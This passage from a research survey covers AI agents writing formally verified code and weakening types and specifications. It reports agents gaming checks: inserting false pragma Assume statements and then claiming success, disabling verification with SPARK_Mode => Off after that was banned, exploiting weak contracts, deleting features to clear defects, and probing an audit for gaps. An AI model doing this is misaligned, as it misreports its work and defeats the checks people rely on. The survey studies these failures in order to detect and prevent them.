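| Serbanuta and colleagues | specification and code | proof | 100% |
| Ganguly and colleagues | agent-written statement and code | proof | 52.7% |
| Lwin | theorem, code and repository | proof | 100 of 100 theorems |
| Ye and colleagues | specifications and signatures | code and proof for a whole repository | 27 of 43 repositories |

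With expert help, agents can already verify a whole system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. If both researchers worked on it throughout, their effort was under seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's 8,700 lines. The two projects proved different theorems, so the comparison is rough.

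Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the logical framework and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications, and their prompts came to about three times the length of their paper. They gave the agents much of the structure that Vero's agents failed to find. People had also written the kernel, so the project doesn't show that agents could write a verified one. But the researchers never had to inspect the 1.6 million lines, and the attempt to prove the kernel correct exposed 11 bugs in it.

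Their main theorem covers several commands. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The theorem does not require any output, so a system that froze would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that it is easy to test whether the system freezes by running xv6 and typing the command.

### Verified programs with almost nothing to verify

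A high rate of verified programs shows little if their specifications are nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They ran it ten times with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

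This happens because the worked example in the method's prompt specifies what the function should do only through test cases, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks when the program runs. So for most programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the answer was right. A version of `withdraw` that returned the old balance would also pass.

Vempaty and colleagues suggest an automatic check that requires at least one postcondition to mention a condition defined in a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed. This crude check rejects a good postcondition such as "the result equals twice the input" if the author wrote it inline, and it accepts a named condition that requires almost nothing. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the condition requires only that the result not be negative,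 so the function passes even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Their own system applies this check to every program it delivers. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests and the translation tools are correct, those programs met specifications that did not match the problem's requirements.

### Security software written by agents in SPARK

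Benchmarks come with specifications or reference answers, but a working project has to produce its own. *The Prover Is the Judge*, by Tobias Philipp, describes such a project at the German company secunet. Agents wrote cryptographic functions, secure network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, the verifiable subset of Ada.

For each module, the agent started from a published standard or a description in English and worked through a loop:

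1. Write tests that can be run.
2. Write the types and contracts.
3. Write the code, with loop invariants and other hints for the prover.
4. Compile it and run the tests.
5. Run SPARK's prover, GNATprove, and sort each failed check by likely cause, such as a real bug, a missing contract or a limit of the prover.
6. Make the cheapest suitable repair and try again.

A human supervisor chose the overall direction, reviewed the results and watched for cheating, but never wrote code, contracts or proof steps. The agents used GPT-5.5 at first and later Claude Opus 4.8, and the change made no noticeable difference to quality.

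GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations across 77,700 lines of code. Of these, 5,039 belong to a data structure that a person wrote. The total also combines two very different levels of assurance:

| Software | What GNATprove established | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 (established cryptography) | the code computes the specified function | standard test data |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM (designed to resist quantum computers) | no run-time errors | official test data |
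| TLS, IKEv2 and SSH (secure connections) | no run-time errors | trials with other implementations; test data for TLS |
| Certificate authority | the parsers follow the format; elsewhere, no run-time errors | unit tests and use over TLS |
| Hash map (written by a person) | the code behaves like an abstract map | unit tests |

Absence of run-time errors means no overflow, no reading outside an array and no use of a variable before it has a value. This is valuable for security software because attackers often exploit such errors, but it is much weaker than correctness. For example, an encryption function that returned its input unchanged could have no run-time errors.

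Philipp estimates, from one module, that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version of FrodoKEM, while supervising the agent took about six hours, a factor of 40. Including the time for review and for preparing the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20.

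The comparison covers one module, one developer and one supervisor, which is too little to support a general figure, and Philipp calls it illustrative only. The proofs for both versions of FrodoKEM also covered only run-time errors, so the ratio is weak evidence of what proving full correctness would require. The direction of the result is still believable, since three supervised modules together took about 16 hours of a person's time and €150 in model fees.

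The prover missed some defects. FrodoKEM packs a message into a table of numbers, and the number of message bits in each entry depends on the security level. The agent's encoder always used two bits, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. GNATprove still discharged every proof obligation, and the code passed the official test data for that set. The test data for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

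The proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, so no proof obligation specified what the encoder should return. Philipp describes the fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is better described as an unstated property. This matters in practice because a reviewer could have read every contract GNATprove had checked and found nothing false.

The second defect was in SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers. Both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. Write K for the secret they share, H for a hash of their opening messages, and X for a letter that identifies the key. The standard requires

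hash(K, H, X, session number),

but the agent wrote

hash(K, X, H, session number).

GNATprove again proved every proof obligation. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, succeeded because it depends on H and not on the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed.

The failure appeared only because the other side ran independent code. If both sides had run the agent's code, they would have made the same mistake, the keys would have matched, and the test would have passed. For the same reason, Philipp warns about tests that an agent writes for its own code.

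The third case was not an ordinary programming mistake. While working on ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it used a SPARK instruction called pragma Assume, which tells the prover to accept a statement as fact. Applied to withdraw, the trick would look like this:

```ada
Result := Balance + Amount;
pragma Assume (Result <= Balance);
```

The assumption is false for every positive amount, but GNATprove would now accept the claim that the result never exceeds the balance. The agent reported success, and a person found the problem during review.

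Philipp then added a rule to the agent's instructions against using the pragma to silence failed proofs. The agent instead switched verification off for many pieces of code with the setting "SPARK_Mode => Off". This setting cannot be banned outright because code that opens network connections needs it, so Philipp relies on written instructions and human review.

A benchmark can be stricter because its small exercises don't need network connections. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a post on an Ada forum, describes an automatic test harness that rejects both tricks, along with any submission for which GNATprove generated no checks. A working project could get part of the same protection by listing the files in which people have approved the setting and rejecting it everywhere else.

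The prover could not check some requirements. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker can learn about the key from differences in timing. A functional proof doesn't cover this, so the project required the agent's code to pass two measurement tools. The code also had common style faults that no check rejected. The agent copied FrodoKEM's logic for each set of parameters instead of writing it once, and some comments didn't match the code.

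### An attack on a verified compression library

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an outside test of lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that de Moura presented as the main example of verified software. A programmer had a Claude agent attack the code over a weekend, after removing all theorems and documentation so that the agent would not see that the code had proofs and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105 million runs.

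It found no memory errors in the verified code. Without knowing about the proofs, it judged the library one of the most memory-safe it had analysed. But it found two other bugs.

One bug was in the ZIP archive reader. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes could crash the program. No theorem covered the archive reader. The library's best-known theorem wouldn't have helped, because it applies to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any data.

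The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using 64-bit numbers that start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file claims the largest possible size, the sum becomes

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. This is a classic security hole, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Every proof about a compiled Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it.

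The blog post cites an earlier example of this pattern. A 2011 study tested the verified C compiler CompCert with random programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### What caused each defect

The defects in these projects have three kinds of cause. The specification can be wrong, so that the proof establishes an unintended property. The specification can omit a property, so that the proof does not cover it. The trusted base can be faulty, so that the proof depends on something false. The trusted base includes any unproved assumption that an agent inserts.

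| Defect | Cause | What a person still had to read or test |
|---|---|---|
| Most of CLEVER's 80 flawed references | wrong specification | the formal text against the English description |
| Maximum function that may return 0 | wrong specification | the definition behind the condition's name |
| FrodoKEM encoder | unstated property | official test data for every set of parameters |
| SSH key derivation | unstated property | a connection to an independent implementation |
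| Crash in lean-zip's archive reader | unstated property | malformed files, and which parts had theorems |
| ML-KEM obligations assumed, not proved | trusted base | every use of pragma Assume and SPARK_Mode |
| Overflow in Lean's runtime | trusted base | the runtime, with extreme inputs |
| Error in the hardware model used for xv6 | trusted base | the model of the processor |

The last row comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who found a bug in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor while trying to prove things about it. They also removed the compiler, a common item, from their trusted base. Their theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so a compiler bug could not invalidate it. The SPARK proofs are about source code and depend on an unverified compiler.

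None of this required anyone to read a proof, which saves work, but the work that remains depends on the cause of the problem. A tool can list every assumption and disabled check in a project within seconds, so the ML-KEM problem is easy to find once somebody knows to check for it. Faults in a runtime or a processor model are harder to find, but many projects share them, so a single repair helps them all. Wrong specifications and unstated properties have to be found separately in each project.

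Philipp's project had unusually good ways to find these errors. Standards bodies had published test data for most of its cryptography, and testing against OpenSSH exposed the transposed fields. A bank that asks an agent to write a withdraw function has no official test data for its own fees and no other bank with the same rules to test against.

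## Evidence that agents weaken annotations and specifications

When an agent's code fails a check, the agent can repair the code or change the annotation that the code violates. If the annotation was too weak to begin with, wrong code passes and the agent has no need to change anything. With withdraw, the possibilities look like this:

- **Loosening a type.** The agent changes the amount from a number to `any`.
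- **Altering a specification.** The agent edits the contract it was given, for example by reducing the postcondition to "true", or it adds an assumption in place of a proof.
- **Exploiting a weak specification.** The contract only ever required a result between 0 and the balance, and the agent returns the old balance.

A reviewer can find a loosened type or an altered specification by comparing the annotations before and after the agent's work. This comparison won't show that an agent exploited a weak specification, because the annotations haven't changed.

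### The dynamic type in agents' pull requests

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) provides the main evidence on loosened types. It uses the AIDev collection of GitHub pull requests, which covers OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A pattern-matching program picked out TypeScript changes that seemed to involve types. One copy of GPT-4o then judged each change, and a second copy reviewed the judgment. This left 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people.

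On average, the agents' requests added the type `any` 2.16 times, about nine times as often as the human requests (0.24). Cursor added 2.46 `any` types for each one it removed and Codex added 2.34, while Copilot removed more than it added. The agents also used more of TypeScript's advanced type features, averaging 5.5 to 6.7 different ones per request, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for people.

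Some of those features bypass checks. Agents more often used type assertions and a related feature, the non-null assertion, which declares that a value is not missing:

```typescript
function balanceOf(customer: Customer | null): number {
  return customer!.balance;
}
```

The exclamation mark makes the compiler accept the code, but the code still crashes if there is no customer. Checks for missing values caught more than a third of the bugs that TypeScript found in the JavaScript replay, so each of these assertions turns off one of the compiler's most productive checks at that point in the code.

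### How much the ninefold difference shows

The average hides a very uneven distribution. Lee and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.32. This is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation s, a measure of how much the counts vary from request to request:

0.32 = (2.16 − 0.24) / s, so s = 6.

A standard deviation of 6 is large for a mean of 2.16. If the agents' counts vary at least as much as the human ones, then the average `any` that an agent added was in a request that added at least

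(6² + 2.16²) / 2.16 ≈ 19

of them. A minority of requests therefore account for much of the total. A test based on ranks, which a few extreme requests can't dominate, still found a clear difference between agents and people (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷). Agents in this sample did tend to add more, but "nine times" does not describe a typical request.

Lee and colleagues also did not scale the counts by the size of the change. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' and people's requests in AIDev had almost the same median size across all languages, 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for people. This is some evidence that differences in size did not skew the counts, but the sizes may be less similar among the 814 requests that passed the filter. Agents used every type feature in the study more often, including those that make checking stricter,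 as we would expect if their requests contained more typed code.

Agents and people also did different tasks. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 43% of the agents' requests added features, compared with 28% of the human ones. People did more maintenance and build work, which involves fewer new type declarations. An agent that writes a new function with an `any` parameter has left something unchecked but hasn't weakened an existing annotation, and the counts don't separate these cases from edits that replaced a precise type with `any`.

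The human figure is suspiciously low. Bogner and Merkel found about one `any` per 100 lines in TypeScript applications from before agents were common. At that rate, the human figure of 0.24 corresponds to 24 lines of new code, and the agent figure of 2.16 to 216 lines. Either the human requests in the sample were small or some of their data is missing. Data could be missing because AIDev does not include the commits for human requests. Pham and Ghaleb had to download them from GitHub, as did *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026). Lee and colleagues do not describe this step. If some of the human patches were missing or incomplete, the human count of `any` would be too low.

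The filter could also have distorted the comparison. It selected requests partly by searching for changes to types, including conversions from `any`, so it tended to favour requests containing the behaviour that the study then counted. Lee and colleagues report perfect accuracy for the filter's GPT-4o stage, but they tested it on no more than 50 hand-labelled requests. A filter that misclassified 6% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 50 correctly.

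The study is reasonable evidence that agents' changes to typed code from the first half of 2025 added more `any` types than people's did. It is weak evidence about how many more an agent would add than a person doing the same task, and it doesn't cover current models. A better design would compare the code before and after each change. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) does this for other quality problems by running the same analysis tools on both versions for each AI-written commit.

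### Whether reviewers let the looser code through

Lee and colleagues were surprised that agents' requests had a higher acceptance rate than people's, despite all the `any` types. They suggest that projects may be accumulating hidden problems as a result. But the published percentages leave out most of the human requests:

| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
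| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 52% | 91% |

Whatever explains the third row, 25.3% is not a meaningful acceptance rate for people. If the requests in that row were still open, people had a far higher acceptance rate than agents among decided requests. But it would be strange for 72% of the human requests to be open, since Pham and Ghaleb found that about 93% of both the human and the agent requests in AIDev had closed. The status of many human requests may instead have been missing from the data.

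Other studies also find that projects merge human pull requests more often than agents'. Pham and Ghaleb report that projects merged 82.8% of closed human requests and 76.8% of closed agent requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, found larger gaps of 15 to 40 percentage points soon after many of the agents came out. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that configures servers. Within the same repository, the merge rate was 8.4 points lower for agent requests that disclosed the agent than for human requests, and 2.1 points lower for agent requests that did not. Across repositories, the undisclosed agent requests had a merge rate 1.6 points higher than human ones, apparently because agents were working in projects that merge a larger share of all requests.

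Even an accurate merge rate would not show whether reviewers noticed the loosened types. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 38% of 600 rejected agent pull requests had received no meaningful human review, so many rejections were not judgments of the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found no visible feedback or commits from reviewers in 79% of them. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to say, but they can rarely have objected to an added `any` in the pull request itself.

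### Why people use the dynamic type

Programmers sometimes add `any` for reasons other than getting around the type checker. Nsofor and Greenman read thousands of annotations in Python projects to find out why people use `Any`. They identified eight patterns and wrote programs to count some of them across 221 projects.

| Pattern | Count | What would make the type precise |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary whose keys hold different kinds of value | 6,831 signatures | a more expressive type checker |
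| Function that takes another function and returns a modified version | 906 functions | a more expressive type checker |
| Method that departs from its parent class's types, with a comment that silences the error | 652 comments | usually a redesign |
| Type variable (a placeholder for a type) with no limits on what can fill it | 471 variables | a stated limit |

The remaining patterns include methods that return their own object, functions whose inputs should share a type, and details that don't matter to the code. Another group has no clear reason. In one project, a function that always raises an error had the return type Any, although Python has a type for functions that never return.

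In the first two rows, mypy cannot express the right type, so an agent that writes `Any` there does no worse than an experienced programmer. To interpret the ninefold difference, someone would have to classify the roughly 1,180 `any` types by why the agents added them. The reasons would differ somewhat from those in Python, because TypeScript can describe some dictionaries more precisely.

Counting the word Any also misses parameters with no annotation. Nsofor and Greenman used a tool to extract the types in their 221 projects and got 318,564 lines containing Any, many of them from unannotated parameters. Removing uninteresting cases and duplicates left 41,447 lines.

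### Suppressions marked for a person to review

An agent can also bypass a checker openly and give its reason. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system in which agents add types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a comment that suppresses the error. The comment marks the error for human review if it looks like a real bug, or explains why the checker rejects the code if the code is valid.

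Pohle ran the system on two commercial projects with 81,000 lines in total. It cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25, a task that had taken an experienced developer a full working day. But it suppressed more errors than it fixed. On average, the finished code contained 383 suppressions that Pohle considers necessary and 26 that better tracing would have avoided, for example where an agent silenced a bug everywhere it appeared instead of at its source. If a person spent a minute on each of the 409 suppressions, the review would take almost seven hours and use up most of the time saved. The labels let the reviewer start with the suspected bugs, but the agent decides which errors get that label.

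To catch accidental changes in behaviour, the system converts the code to plain JavaScript after each edit and alerts the agent if the result differs from the original. This check lets the agents work on projects that have no tests, but it can't detect a loosened type because the conversion removes types.

*CodeCureAgent* (2025) applies a similar idea to warnings from code-analysis tools. One agent decides whether each warning is real, and a second uses the first agent's explanation to fix the real ones and suppress the false ones. In these designs, a suppression is a claim that somebody can check. Counting escape hatches would penalise these designs, even though an explained suppression is much easier to supervise than an unexplained `any`.

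### Changing the specification or assuming the proof

The evidence that agents alter formal specifications consists mostly of individual cases, such as the SPARK agent that assumed statements it could not prove. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) gives a more detailed account of assumptions in a project where people were watching for them. The project used Verus to verify a doubly linked list, in which each item links to the next and previous items. The proofs are hard because every change has to keep the two sets of links consistent.

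The researchers first wrote a deliberately simple version by hand, with nine assumptions and three unproved lemmas. Claude then wrote a much stronger specification that covered all eight public operations, and its first draft had 75 assumptions. Over several rounds, Claude and the researchers replaced 64 of them with proofs. At the end, Verus reported 45 items verified and no errors, but 11 assumptions remained.

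All 11 concerned the connection between the chain of links in memory and the abstract sequence of items the list is supposed to represent. A reader who saw only "45 verified, 0 errors" would not know that this connection was unproved. The researchers also had to remind the agent of things it had left out of the proof.

The case doesn't show that agents assume more than people do. The handwritten version had fewer assumptions partly because its contracts were weaker, and removing the contracts altogether would have reduced the number of assumptions to zero. Having fewer assumptions is an improvement only if the specification stays at least as strong, so a reviewer has to check both.

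Researchers who train models to write verified code expect the models to alter contracts, so they build defences against this. One defence, from a 2026 master's thesis by Max Tan at MIT, compares the preconditions and postconditions in the finished program with those in the task and withholds the reward if they differ. It also rejects some Dafny constructs that bypass verification. These precautions don't show how often an agent working on ordinary software would change a contract. There seems to be no count of such changes by agents to compare with Estler and colleagues' human baseline.

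### Training against weak contracts

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Tan used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs. The contracts stayed fixed, but many of them were weak. In this kind of training, the model produces several answers to each task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An answer scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise.

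On 265 tasks held back from training, the average score rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan's summary gives this as an increase in "verified reward" from 2.2% to 58.1%, which is easy to mistake for a pass rate. Let v be the share of answers that verified and b the share that only compiled. Then

v + 0.1b = 0.581, and b can be at most 1 − v,

so v is at least (0.581 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 53%. The true pass rate at the peak was therefore between 53% and 58%. Before training, it was at most 2.2%.

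Tan then read the model's answers to five of the 265 tasks, which the system had recorded throughout training. The answers had become short and repetitive, and some exploited the specification. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the contract used a helper function that computed the right answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called that function.

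Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but only the cowbell program is a problem for oversight, because it is wrong and its proof would mislead anyone who relied on it. The farm program is a poor training exercise, since the model didn't have to work anything out, but it is correct and a supervisor would have no reason to object to it. A contract strong enough to determine what a simple function returns will often contain the solution. The full contract for withdraw, for example, is "leaky" by the same standard, because its postcondition, result == balance - amount, contains the whole solution.

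Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak contracts, but Tan's next step suggests that such contracts were widespread. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution it revealed. Of these tasks, 1,149 passed. Among tasks from the same source as the original training set, 196 of 677 passed, though some of the others failed only because they were too easy.

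The scores fell sharply on the filtered tasks. Tan later switched to a larger model that could make up to four tries and read Dafny's error messages between attempts.

| Run | Model | Attempts | Before training | Best | Final | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7 billion parameters | 1 | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% | average score |
| Filtered tasks | 7 billion parameters | 1 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% | average score |
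| Filtered tasks, new set-up | 30 billion parameters | up to 4 | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% | share verified |

The thesis summarises the last two rows as a rise in the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 9.7% is an average score from the end of a run that had done much better earlier. The model, the number of attempts and the scoring also changed, so the rise can't be credited to the error messages, as Tan acknowledges. In the recorded validation runs, 87 of the 90 verified programs passed on the first attempt, so few of the successes involved repair.

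The model could return 0 for the cowbells without changing the contract. It also need not have intended to cheat, because the training reinforced whatever Dafny accepted. The result is therefore relevant to larger models that companies train against automatic checkers, although a model this small is a poor guide to how often current agents would do the same. This case is easy to defend against, because anyone who read "the result is not negative" beside a description of the task would see that the contract was too weak.

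### Deleting the feature instead of repairing it

Tan's model also often discarded its work. In the training records, 558 sequences began with a failed attempt, and in 293 of these the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty replacement. Much more capable agents also sometimes remove code, and they can succeed by doing so.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature to a well-known open-source project. Most defects broke a project's own rules, such as which parts of the program may depend on which. Wynter asked three Claude models to review the changes and fix any problems, five times per request. The models could not compile the code or run tests.

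The agent often eliminated the defect by removing the new feature, usually by deleting the file that contained it. The table gives the number of runs out of 125. In the last two columns, the agent also received a list of rule violations from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. For the last column, CodeAssure included an extra check that reports deleted files.

| Model | Defect gone, working alone | Feature removed, working alone | Feature removed, with findings only | Feature removed, with findings and deletion check |
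|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The defect was gone after 80% of Fable's runs, but the code also compiled and kept the feature in 45%, slightly less than for the cheaper Sonnet. Fable also removed the feature in five of 25 runs on requests that contained no defect. The larger models removed features more often, but three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

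A maintainer may well prefer no new feature to one that breaks the project's rules, so deletion isn't always a mistake. The instruction to fix any problems the request introduced also permitted deletion if read literally. But the person who asked for the feature presumably wanted it, and an agent that removes it has made that decision for them.

With the deletion check on, agents mostly rewrote the code and kept the feature, which shows how much their repairs depend on what a checker reports. The checker's findings and the deletion check together raised the share of sound repairs to 69% for Haiku, 90% for Sonnet and 93% for Fable. The check was incomplete, since a later inspection found repairs that had passed automatic scoring but had lost the behaviour the request was meant to add. For Fable, the check's effect on the repair rate was not statistically significant, because it came from only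 a few of the 25 requests.

Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and the checker knew the rules that the defects broke. Agents working alone also had different instructions from agents that received findings. These problems cast more doubt on the comparison between the two groups than on the observation that agents working alone often deleted features, which the public record of outcomes supports.

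None of these defects was a type error or a broken contract, so the study does not measure whether agents weaken annotations. The same scoring problem applies to type errors, however. A type error disappears whether an agent corrects the code or removes the type, so a team that counts only the remaining errors will count both as repairs.

One of Wynter's requests produced something closer to an edited annotation. It made a new input to a shared function compulsory, but four existing calls didn't supply that input. An agent could correct the four calls or give the input a default value, which would make the calls valid unchanged. Sonnet and Fable chose the default in every run, and Wynter counts this as a repair. Whether it is one depends on why the input was compulsory. A default is harmless if the input controls the layout of a report. But if the input is the currency of a payment, the programmer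 may have made it compulsory so that the checker would report any call that omitted it, and a default stops those reports.

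## How weakening can be measured

When an agent edits annotations along with code, a passing check no longer shows that the checker rules out as many wrong programs as before. Counting escape hatches is a quick way to look for this weakening, but it misses a lot. Comparing what the old and new contracts allow is more exact, but it works only for code that has contracts.

### Counting escape hatches

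The cheapest measure is the number of escape hatches that a change adds, A, and the number it removes, R, relative to the number of changed lines, L:

added per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × A / L

removed per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × R / L

Dividing by L lets a team compare large and small changes, which the counts of `any` in agents' pull requests did not allow. The two rates are best reported separately, because a change that removes ten harmless uses of `any` and adds ten to the payment code has a net count of zero. An agent can also lower both rates by reformatting a file, which increases L, so a team should keep the raw counts too.

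The result depends on which escape hatches are counted. When Antoneac and colleagues had agents write Verus proofs for different versions of their linked list, one run with Claude 4.6 produced 1,122 lines with 18 assumptions and one axiom, which is a function or lemma whose contract Verus accepts without checking any code or proof. Another run with the same model, on a list from Rust's standard library, produced 485 lines with no assumptions and eight axioms. The first run has 16 assumptions per 1,000 lines and the second has none, but counting axioms as well gives about 17 per 1,000 lines for each. The axioms may have been justified, because Verus has limited support for library types that hide their internals, but counting them doesn't show whether they were.

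Type coverage is the share of a program's expressions to which the checker gives a type other than `any`. It shows how far the effect of an escape hatch spreads. Suppose 900 of a program's 1,000 expressions have such a type, so coverage is 90%. An agent then changes one declaration to `any`, which leaves 30 more expressions unchecked, and adds a feature with 400 fully typed expressions. Coverage rises to 90.7% (1,270 of 1,400), although the checker now covers less of the old code. A supervisor needs the figure for the original 1,000 expressions alone, which fell to 87%.

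Both measures miss changes to the checker's settings. For example, switching off `strictNullChecks` weakens checking without adding escape hatches, so a team has to use the same settings for every comparison.

### Comparing contracts clause by clause

A program can compare an edited contract with the original and reject the edit if anything important has changed. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, describe a validator that does this for 488 mathematical problems translated into Dafny. It accepts a model's proof only if:

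- Dafny verifies the file without errors or warnings;
- the preconditions are exactly the original ones;
- the postconditions include all the original ones, though the model may add others;
- the model has added no axioms or assumptions.

The validator allows added postconditions because they can only strengthen a contract. It rejects the removal of a precondition, even though that would also strengthen the contract. This keeps the rule simple but causes some false alarms. A team working on ordinary software could send the changed clauses to a solver, which can often distinguish a harmless edit from one that weakens the contract.

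Bakšys and colleagues report that weak evaluation scripts for other benchmarks, including DafnyBench, accept solutions that break these rules. Some published DafnyBench scores may therefore count proofs of altered statements.

Comparing the clauses is not enough if they use definitions from elsewhere. Suppose the precondition of `withdraw` calls a helper:

```dafny
predicate allowed(balance: int, amount: int) {
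  0 <= amount <= balance
}

method withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (result: int)
  requires allowed(balance, amount)
  ensures result == balance - amount
```

If an agent changes the helper's body to `amount == 0 <= balance`, the text of the method's contract stays the same, but the contract now covers only withdrawals of zero. The comparison therefore has to include every definition a contract depends on.

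### Scoring an altered specification below an honest attempt

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) builds a comparison of this kind into the training of agents. An agent receives a fixed specification, writes the code and the proof, and can consult the verifier over up to 20 turns. An audit then extracts the specification from each submitted program and requires it to match the original. The audit also searches for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof, such as assumptions, axioms and directives that exclude code from verification.

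The score gives partial credit for incomplete proofs. The researchers sort proof obligations into categories, such as postconditions and safety checks. For each category c, let N be the number of obligations in the task, e the number that the submission fails to prove, and w the category's weight. Then

r = max(0, N − e) / N

Ω = (sum of w × r) / (sum of w),

where the sums cover the categories that the task contains. When the agent writes code, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. The researchers fix N before the agent starts, so the agent can't improve its score by giving itself easier obligations. The full score is

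s = Ω − 1 × [specification altered] − 3 × [obligation assumed] + 2 × [verified honestly],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

In an invented task with two postconditions and four safety checks, the agent can't prove one of the postconditions. Its honest attempt scores (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. The table shows how its other options compare.

| Submission | Possible scores | Score in the example |
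|---|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Incomplete proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes an obligation | −2 or lower | −2 |

An agent that deletes the difficult postcondition therefore scores lower than one that admits failure, unless the honest agent proves nothing, in which case both score 0.

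The largest model in the study, with 35 billion parameters, verified 66.1% of the held-out DafnyBench tasks before training and 93.5% after training with partial credit. With a pass-or-fail reward, it reached only 71.0%. The gap is due to partial credit, not the audit, because both rewards required an honest proof. Both post-training figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks.

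The audit also provides one of the few counts of altered contracts. Early in training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size, although the agents were told not to change the specification. For the largest model, the rate later fell to near zero. The early rates overstate weakening, because the audit also rejects submissions that strengthen a contract. They also come from fairly small models working on exercises, so they can't be compared with the rate at which people change contracts in working projects.

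The audit's search for forbidden constructs is less reliable than its check that the specification matches a known original, because the search finds only the constructs on its list. In one recorded episode, the contract was impossible to satisfy, and the agent added an assumption to get around this. The audit penalised it, and on the next turn the agent reasoned openly about whether a differently worded assumption would get through. The agent can easily look for gaps in the list because it can run the audit itself and only its best submission counts.

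People must be able to read a specification, even if it is intact. The median specification in DafnyBench has 16 lines. The researchers' other benchmark, SWE-Proof, pairs each of 500 real issues from Python projects with a small verifiable program that models the behaviour the fix requires, and its median specification has 117 lines. On tasks where the agent only writes the proof, it receives 158 lines on average, 122 of them specification, so someone who read only the specification would skip less than a quarter of the text.

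The proof covers the model program, not the project's own code. When Ma and colleagues also asked for a patch, the agent verified about 95 of 109 model programs in its last evaluation, but only 79 patches passed the project's tests. So in at least 16 cases, the agent proved the model correct against an intact specification but delivered a patch that failed.

### How many results a contract allows

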